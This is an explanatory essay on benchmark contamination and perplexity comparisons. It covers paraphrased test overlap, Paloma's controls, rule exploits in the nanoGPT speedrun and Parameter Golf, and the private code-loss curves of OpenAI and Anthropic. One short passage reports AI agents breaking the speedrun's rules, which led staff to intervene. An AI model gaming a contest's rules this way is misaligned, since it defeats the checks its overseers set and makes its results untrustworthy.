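RETRO looks up similar passages in a database while it makes predictions, so it can benefit a great deal from any test text in that database. Its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 18.97 when it searched Wikipedia and 3.92 when it searched a collection of 1.8 trillion tokens. The RETRO paper attributes part of this drop to overlap with the test set that deduplication had missed.

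Test text that overlaps with the training data may be easier to predict even for models that never trained on it. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) found that nearly two-thirds of the evaluation sentences in LibriSpeech, a speech-recognition benchmark made from audiobooks, came from books in The Pile. Models trained on The Pile predicted these sentences slightly better than the others, but so did n-gram models trained on neither group. The difference in perplexity was therefore not clear evidence of memorization.

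### Testing on newer text

RETRO's developers also tested it on Wikipedia articles added or heavily changed in September 2021, months after the team collected its training data. They removed new articles that strongly overlapped with older text. Looking up passages still improved the score at every model size, so copying test text can't explain the whole benefit.

Huang and colleagues used the newest text they could find because most developers do not disclose their training data. They collected 131 million characters of web pages and 101 million characters of mathematics papers from September and October 2023, and 98 million characters of code from June to September. However, their 2024 comparison included models released that year, such as Jamba and StarCoder2, whose developers could have collected some of the same text.

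Newer text can also help check whether a model has memorized an older benchmark. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) compares a model's perplexity on a benchmark with its perplexity on two sets of Wikipedia articles, one from the period its training data covers and one from June and July 2023, after training. If the model's perplexity on the benchmark is close to its perplexity on the older articles, it may have memorized the benchmark.

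This comparison has the same difficulty as the one with LibriSpeech. Using new articles prevents direct copying, but they contain names and events more recent than the training data, which can raise perplexity even if the model has memorized nothing, as in the experiments with splits by date.

### Copies in different words

An n-gram check can't reliably find a reworded test passage and would miss nearly all of a translated one. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for matches in meaning instead. They used a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and looked for training texts with embeddings close to those of test problems. They then used a language model to classify whether solving the training example would be enough to solve the test problem.

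They applied this method to a 1% sample of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, an open model, and to all the data from its later training. Computing embeddings for 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight H100 processors. They found a match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of those from CodeForces, a programming contest site. A 13-gram filter would have removed 0.10% of the confirmed MBPP pairs and 6.09% of the CodeForces pairs. All the standard filters combined would have removed only 0.57% of the MBPP pairs and 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs.

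These matches did not necessarily come from the benchmarks. One is a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written independently. Training on it could still help a model solve the test problem.

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured the effect of such matches on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. They trained three existing models on reworded versions of half the problems, with four versions of each problem per 10,000 training examples. Accuracy on the other half was about 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after training without the reworded versions.

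Two experiments that added test material during pretraining found no comparable benefit. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on copies of the 5,000-problem test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The gains disappeared when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on paraphrased MMLU questions, which did not help the models answer the originals. Reworded text may matter more late in training, or for models capable enough to learn a method from it.

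All these results are for accuracy. Perplexity depends on exact wording, so a paraphrase in the training data should lower it less than an exact copy would, but the names and facts in the paraphrase could still lower it somewhat. When Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies, the models could recover personal details in response to new prompts. The models would probably also predict those details better in the original biographies. A translation could also lower perplexity, especially where it leaves names and figures unchanged.

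### How much overlap changes the score

Exact copies of a test set in the training data can lower a model's loss on that test well before they improve its written answers. Schaeffer and colleagues trained separate models with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in their training data. With one copy, almost all the models had a test loss below 3.594 nats, the team's estimate of the lowest loss achievable with unlimited computation and clean training text. But the share of problems they solved stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies, then rose sharply at about 100. Loss improves with each token the model predicts better, even if one wrong step still makes its written solution fail.

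A single copy of the test set would probably have less effect in a current web corpus. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the smallest model trained on about 680 million, so one copy made up 0.2% of its training text. Some of the drop in loss may also have come from learning the style of competition mathematics.

In one comparison by Tseng and colleagues, training once on the books that contained the test sentences lowered perplexity on those sentences from 126.34 to 123.84, or 0.03 bits per word. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, including the books twice lowered perplexity by 4.7 points. To separate the effect of style from that of the test sentences, the team also trained a model of the same size on other books from LibriSpeech. This lowered perplexity by only 0.6 points, so most of the gain came from the test sentences. The error rates of speech recognisers built from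 these models barely changed.

Wei and colleagues inserted passages and test questions up to 256 times into much larger training sets. When trained on 100 billion tokens, their 8-billion-parameter model had a measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages after 4 copies, but showed signs of verbatim recall only after 16. Accuracy on some question-answering tests rose after a single copy. In two of these tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, the model's answer is the option with the lowest loss, so a small change in loss can change the result.

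The effect depends on more than the number of copies. Wei and colleagues found weaker memorization when they spread the same copies over 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, although Tseng and colleagues found no clear weakening between 15 and 60 billion. Timing also matters. Models that trained on the inserted text only in the first quarter of training had forgotten it by the end, while those that trained on it in the last quarter showed stronger memorization than usual. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English models, also reports a substantial effect from adding test sets late in training.

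Overlap with the training data lowers a benchmark's average loss by the share of test words that overlap multiplied by the average reduction in loss on those words. If 3.75% of the words overlap and the model's loss on each falls by 0.03 bits, its perplexity falls by less than 0.1%. If the model has memorized those words and its loss on each falls by 5 bits, the average loss falls by 0.19 bits and perplexity by 12%. The overlap percentage alone is therefore not enough to tell how much the overlap affects the result.

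*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that developers deliberately add some test examples to the training data to measure the effect of overlap directly. They would then use the model's results on those examples to correct its score on other test examples that overlap with the training data. The paper tests this with the Hubble models, using about 4,000 examples for calibration and simulated test sets in which 30% of the examples overlap. The method requires control over training, and the added examples can no longer serve as a clean test.

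### Similar vocabulary without copied text

Training data can also favour a benchmark without containing any of its passages. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how closely the word frequencies of a training corpus match those of a benchmark:

unigram cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the corresponding share in the training corpus. The result is the loss, in bits per word, of a model that ignores context and gives each word a probability equal to its share of the training corpus. It does not measure copied text, since shuffling the words would not change it.

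Kim and colleagues trained models on four web corpora and found that a lower unigram cross-entropy generally went with higher accuracy on ten benchmarks. They then selected the 20% of one corpus, DCLM, that best matched the word frequencies of seven question-answering tests. This lowered the cross-entropy from 11.17 to 10.92 bits. A 3.33-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text averaged 66.3% on those tests, compared with 63.0% for one trained on a random selection.

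To check whether copied test questions caused the gain, the team removed every DCLM document that shared a 13-gram with the benchmarks, about 0.13% of the total. It then repeated the selection and trained smaller models of 1.34 billion parameters. These outperformed models trained on random text by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.1 before the removal, and each model's accuracy changed by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on overlap that an n-gram check can find.

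## Keeping scores comparable between laboratories

Developers can raise a model's benchmark results by choosing training text that resembles the test, even after deleting every copied passage. A difference between two laboratories' scores therefore reflects their training data as well as their methods. If the laboratories also test on different text, their scores may not be comparable at all.

| What the laboratories share | Example | What a difference in score reflects |
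|---|---|---|
| Training and test text | One Billion Word Benchmark | Model design, training method and amount of computation |
| Test text only | Paloma | Design, method and computation, plus the training text and any overlap with the test |
| Neither | OpenAI's and Anthropic's private sets | Everything above, plus the difference between the two test texts |

All three rows assume that the laboratories use the same units and the same scoring method.

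### Paloma's 546 domains

Magnusson and colleagues designed Paloma for laboratories that share only the test text. It covers 546 domains of English and computer code, each with its own score. A domain can be a subreddit (a discussion board on Reddit), a programming language or a field of research. The text comes from 16 sources, including the Penn Treebank, WikiText-103, C4 and posts from fringe forums such as 4chan and Gab. The team made two of the sources itself, from the top 100 subreddits and the top 100 programming languages.

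The benchmark comes with five controls: decontamination, training order, subsampling, vocabulary and evaluation format.

To decontaminate a training corpus, the team searches it for paragraphs that also occur in the test text and deletes every document that contains one. It ignores paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens, because short ones recur on unrelated pages. It also skips this step for the code domains, because programs consist largely of short lines that many programmers write the same way. Good scores on those domains are therefore weaker evidence that a model can predict new text.

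Training order affects scores because models retain recent text better than text from early in training. If two models are trained on the same corpus in different orders, one may have processed something similar to a test document just before the test. Using the same random order for both removes this difference and lets researchers determine which documents a half-trained model has processed.

Magnusson and colleagues tested subsampling by drawing repeated samples of different sizes from C4 and measuring how much the perplexity varied. They aimed for at least 100,000 tokens per domain and a million per source. With the spread of 4 bits assumed earlier, 100,000 independent tokens would give a standard error of about 0.9% of perplexity. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the true error is larger, and a 1% lead in a single domain is weak evidence that one model is better.

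To control for differences in vocabulary, laboratories use the same tokeniser or, if they can't, compare scores in bits per byte. The evaluation format also specifies how a program divides long documents.

These controls are practical for a university group training its own models, but a company with a finished model can't easily apply them. It would have to remove Paloma's text from its training data and retrain, probably with a different tokeniser. If it only runs the test, any overlap between its training data and Paloma can affect its score.

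### What a single average hid

To demonstrate the controls, Magnusson and colleagues trained six models with a billion parameters each on about 150 billion tokens. The models had the same design and tokeniser and differed only in their training corpus. Three of the corpora (C4, the English part of mC4, and RefinedWeb) contain only web pages from Common Crawl. The other three (The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma) add sources such as books, research papers and code.

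The models trained only on Common Crawl did unexpectedly badly on many domains. A single perplexity on held-out web pages would have hidden this. For example, suppose a test corpus is 97% web pages and 3% code by bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte on web pages | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Bits per byte on code | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| Average over the corpus | 0.812 | 0.826 |
| Average with equal weight for each domain | 1.000 | 0.765 |

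Model A has the better corpus average even though it needs 71% more bits for code. Weighting the domains equally reverses the ranking, but that isn't neutral either, since few users care as much about each of 100 subreddits as about all of Wikipedia. The separate domain scores let readers choose their own weights.

The same problem arises with individual words. Magnusson and colleagues found that the most frequent strings account for most of the loss. If word counts followed Zipf's law exactly, the 100 most common entries in a vocabulary of 50,000 would make up about 46% of the text. A model can therefore improve its average by predicting commas and "the" slightly better. The team also found that models got worse at predicting some strings as the models grew or trained for longer, even though their average loss improved.

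### Two races on fixed web text

The nanoGPT speedrun and OpenAI's Parameter Golf, which both use FineWeb, return to the One Billion Word practice of giving everyone the same training and test text.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors race to train a model on eight Nvidia H100 processors to a validation loss of 3.28 nats per token, a perplexity of 26.6. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, Andrej Karpathy's original program took the equivalent of 45 minutes in early 2024. Competitors cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and later to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. A student team describes a record of 81.2 seconds in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), about 33 times as fast as Karpathy's program. Because the text, the tokens and the target are fixed, this gain comes from the training method and the software that runs it. The speedrun can't measure progress in choosing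 training data, because the rules forbid competitors from changing the data.

Parameter Golf fixed the computation and the model's size instead. Entrants competed for the lowest bits per byte after ten minutes of training on the same type of hardware. The compressed model and its training code had to fit within 16 megabytes, much as the Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompression program. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions. Paudel and Sheshappanavar's *Parameter Golf* (2026) analyses 2,037 of the submissions and sorts their methods into 84 techniques. The best verified score fell by about 14%, from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte.

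### How competitors exploited the rules

*modded nanogpt*, a copy of the speedrun's rules from early 2025, has only three rules, and each blocks one way of winning without a better training method. Competitors may not alter the stream of training or validation tokens. Otherwise they could train on text that resembled the validation set, or split the validation text into shorter tokens that are easier to predict.

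Competitors must also submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss is at or below 3.28. The loss varies from run to run, so a competitor could otherwise stop training slightly too early, repeat the run and submit a lucky result. This protection weakens when people try many variants. If 100 variants have a true average of exactly 3.28, about one of them should pass the test by chance.

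After the 21st record, the organisers added the third rule, which bans extra settings for the compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the processors. These settings could save a few seconds of training but make compilation take more than half an hour. The organisers then retimed the 21st record under the new rule.

AI agents have also broken the speedrun's rules. When the company Prime Intellect let two agents search for faster methods, its staff intervened about 100 times, mostly for routine checks but also in response to violations.

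Parameter Golf had a subtler problem, because its organisers encouraged new methods of evaluation as well as training. The rules in *record submissions* allow ten minutes for evaluation and input of any length. Many entrants used the ten minutes for test-time training, in which the model keeps learning from the validation text during evaluation. Whether this is fair depends on whether the model is scored on each piece of text before or after learning from it.

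Suppose a model needs 1,100 bits to encode a 1,000-byte passage before training on it, and 700 bits afterwards. An entry that scores the passage before training on it records 1.10 bits per byte, and the training helps only on later passages. An entry that trains first records 0.70, which is a score on training data. The size limit doesn't prevent an entry from training first, because it applies to the submitted file, not to what the model learns afterwards.

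A participant's independent tracker, also called *Parameter Golf*, notes that the organisers closed submissions they had flagged, often for illegal test-time training. They accepted entries that scored each piece of test text before training on it. CodeSOTA (2026) records one such entry, labelled "Legal Score-First TTT", that averaged 1.08279 bits per byte over three runs. The entry follows the contest's rules, but its score isn't comparable with that of a model whose weights stay fixed during the test.

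Another rule, given in *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, allows a program to use training data during evaluation only if that data fits within the 16 megabytes. Without it, an entrant could have attached a large database of web pages to a tiny model.

The conversion to bits per byte can also lower a score without any change in the model's predictions. A program that overcounted the bytes in the validation text by 2% would reduce a score of 1.08 to 1.059. This could easily happen by accident, for instance if a new tokeniser counted some spaces twice.

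Outsiders can find these problems because the code and data are public. Anyone could challenge a Parameter Golf entry on the page where its author submitted it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar counted 1,430 clean scored submissions out of 2,037 in total, but the rest may include unfinished entries as well as ones that broke the rules.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's private sets

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published losses for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on held-out code from its own codebase. Pachocki proposed that laboratories use such measurements to set shared limits on AI development, and Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's curve.

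*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are in nats per token, as Raschka's explanation of the chart implies, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The speedrun's target of 26.6 is roughly ten times as high, but the difference is almost useless for comparing the models, because code repeats names and follows strict grammar, which makes most of its tokens easy to predict.

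Less is publicly known about how OpenAI prepared the text. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. He also relays a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens may be longer. If they covered 3% more code on average, a model that predicted the code equally well would have a 3% higher loss, or 0.937 instead of 0.91. That 0.027 increase is more than OpenAI's average yearly improvement before 2026, so an uncorrected change would make the early part of the curve look flatter than it was.

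Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to unreleased internal models. Faisal describes the test text only as Anthropic's own data. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that each laboratory measures on its own code. Kaplan warns that the two curves can be compared only by shape, not by height.

Neither test set is public, so outsiders can't count its duplicates or check how its builders chose it. A codebase needs careful checks of both, because programmers copy functions between projects, include whole open-source libraries and keep old versions of files. If a company held out random files, many would have near-copies among the remaining files. Fewer would if it held out whole projects or only the newest code. The company's own AI models may also have written some of the code, and newer models might predict that code well because they resemble the model that wrote it.

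The difficulty of comparing the two laboratories can be written out exactly. Let L(A, 1) be the loss of laboratory A's model on test set 1, and L(B, 2) the loss of laboratory B's model on test set 2. Then

L(A, 1) − L(B, 2) = [L(A, 1) − L(B, 1)] + [L(B, 1) − L(B, 2)]

The first bracket compares the two models on the same text, which is what readers want to know. The second compares the difficulty of the two texts for the same model. Both contain L(B, 1), which nobody can measure unless one laboratory gives the other its model or test set.

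### The faster fall since early 2026

Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's curve, leaving out its unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts the speed-up at about four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

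A small test set is unlikely to have produced this bend by chance. Suppose the set had only 100,000 tokens in 100 files, the difference between two models' losses had a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across tokens, and the correlation within a file was 0.01. The standard error of the difference between the models' average losses would then be about 0.005 nats. At 0.156 nats a year, the loss falls by 0.117 nats in nine months, more than 20 times that error. The earlier slope is less certain, and a small error in it changes the "seven times as fast" ratio a lot because the ratio is calculated by dividing by that slope. If the true earlier slope had been 0.035 nats a year, the later fall would have been 4.5 times as fast.

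Apart from any sampling error, the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, as Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Recent models may have trained on a larger share of code. They have probably also trained on newer code, which would help them if the test files are recent too, as in the experiments with splits by date.

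Even if the measurement is right, the bend has more than one possible cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. On this view, a model from around March 2026 combined two years of accumulated research, and OpenAI then trained larger versions with computing power it already had. gw calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

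Anthropic's data fit this explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This comparison uses only the shapes of the curves, as Kaplan recommends, but a change of tokeniser or training data can distort those too.

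METR also found no matching bend in two indices that combine results from many capability tests. In a December 5 note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, three of its researchers offer a possible reason. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning before an answer. Using it well can improve test results even when the underlying model's loss hardly changes. OpenAI's earlier models may have improved mostly in this way, and its later ones more from pretraining.

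oaoage reports examples from Kaplan that show how large such gains can be. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower (137 against 149).

Cotra and Denain say that more data would help to interpret the acceleration, and Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation. If the newest models fell on the old line in that plot, OpenAI had used more computation. If they fell below it, OpenAI had improved its methods or data, or had trained on text more like the test. Losses for the same 13 models on ordinary prose would help to distinguish that last possibility from the others.

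### How much the choice of text matters

Ivanov tested this directly on open-weight models. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured the perplexity of the base model behind each. He used three mixtures of text (code, web pages and miscellaneous material), each made from three datasets. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted the scores to remove the effect of the tokeniser.

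He then fitted a straight-line formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

index = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c measures how much models gain each year without any improvement in perplexity. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so the gain at fixed perplexity is about 52% of the total (interval 35% to 75%). This figure hardly changed when he switched between code, web pages and miscellaneous text.

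His result weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve is misleading because it uses code. If newer models had improved mainly on code, the three mixtures should have given different answers. But the evidence is indirect, because Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models. A company that had recently added a lot of code to its training data could still have a larger bend in its loss on code than on prose. The interval is also wide enough to hide a moderate effect.

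The finding is about a trend across many models, not the ranking of any two. Perplexities on the three mixtures correlated strongly, but those on individual datasets sometimes correlated less strongly. OpenAI's single codebase is more like one dataset than a mixture of three, so a model is more likely to do unusually well or badly on it.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with methods and corpora from different years between 2019 and 2025. They decided that they couldn't use loss on one fixed dataset to compare models trained on different data. With a fixed test text, some of the apparent gain from data would have come from similarity to that text. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which made their results noisier. At their largest scale, better data had reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor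 of 12.0, and better methods by a factor of 3.7.

The two positions are compatible. Patel and Han deliberately changed the training corpus, as in Paloma's six baselines, where a model trained only on web pages could do badly on a whole domain. Ivanov's models are recent and general-purpose, and their developers probably all trained them on large amounts of prose and code. The choice of test text should matter less when laboratories train on similar mixtures.

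### Secrecy and outside checking

OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, illustrates the case for keeping tests secret. The test is a human-checked selection from SWE-bench, a 2023 set of real programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test because they increasingly reflected how much a model had encountered it in training. A private codebase should be largely absent from web crawls, and rival laboratories can't tune their models on it.

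Secrecy gives much weaker protection against the company that owns the text. The company's code is valuable training data for a model that will work on that code, and the company can tune many model variants on the same held-out files. Outsiders have to trust that its staff kept those files out of the training data, searched for near-copies and didn't choose the test set after comparing results. The speedrun and Parameter Golf needed rule changes or disqualifications even though every competitor's code was open to inspection.

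Ivanov published his code but, for copyright reasons, not the text he had collected. Other researchers can ask him for the original files or collect the text again with his scripts, which may not produce identical files. They can then repeat his measurements on the same open-weight models. Later models may have trained on the same pages, so someone would have to build a new set for them.

Laboratories could also make their private scores more comparable without releasing any text. Each could download the same open-weight model, run it privately on its own test set and publish the loss in bits per byte. Suppose laboratory A reports 0.80 for its own model and 0.95 for the open one, while laboratory B reports 0.70 and 0.90. The open model's loss is 0.05 lower on B's text, so about half of B's apparent lead of 0.10 probably comes from the text being easier. This estimate assumes that the two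 texts differ in difficulty by the same amount for every model, which is only roughly true. Using several open models would give a better estimate than using one.
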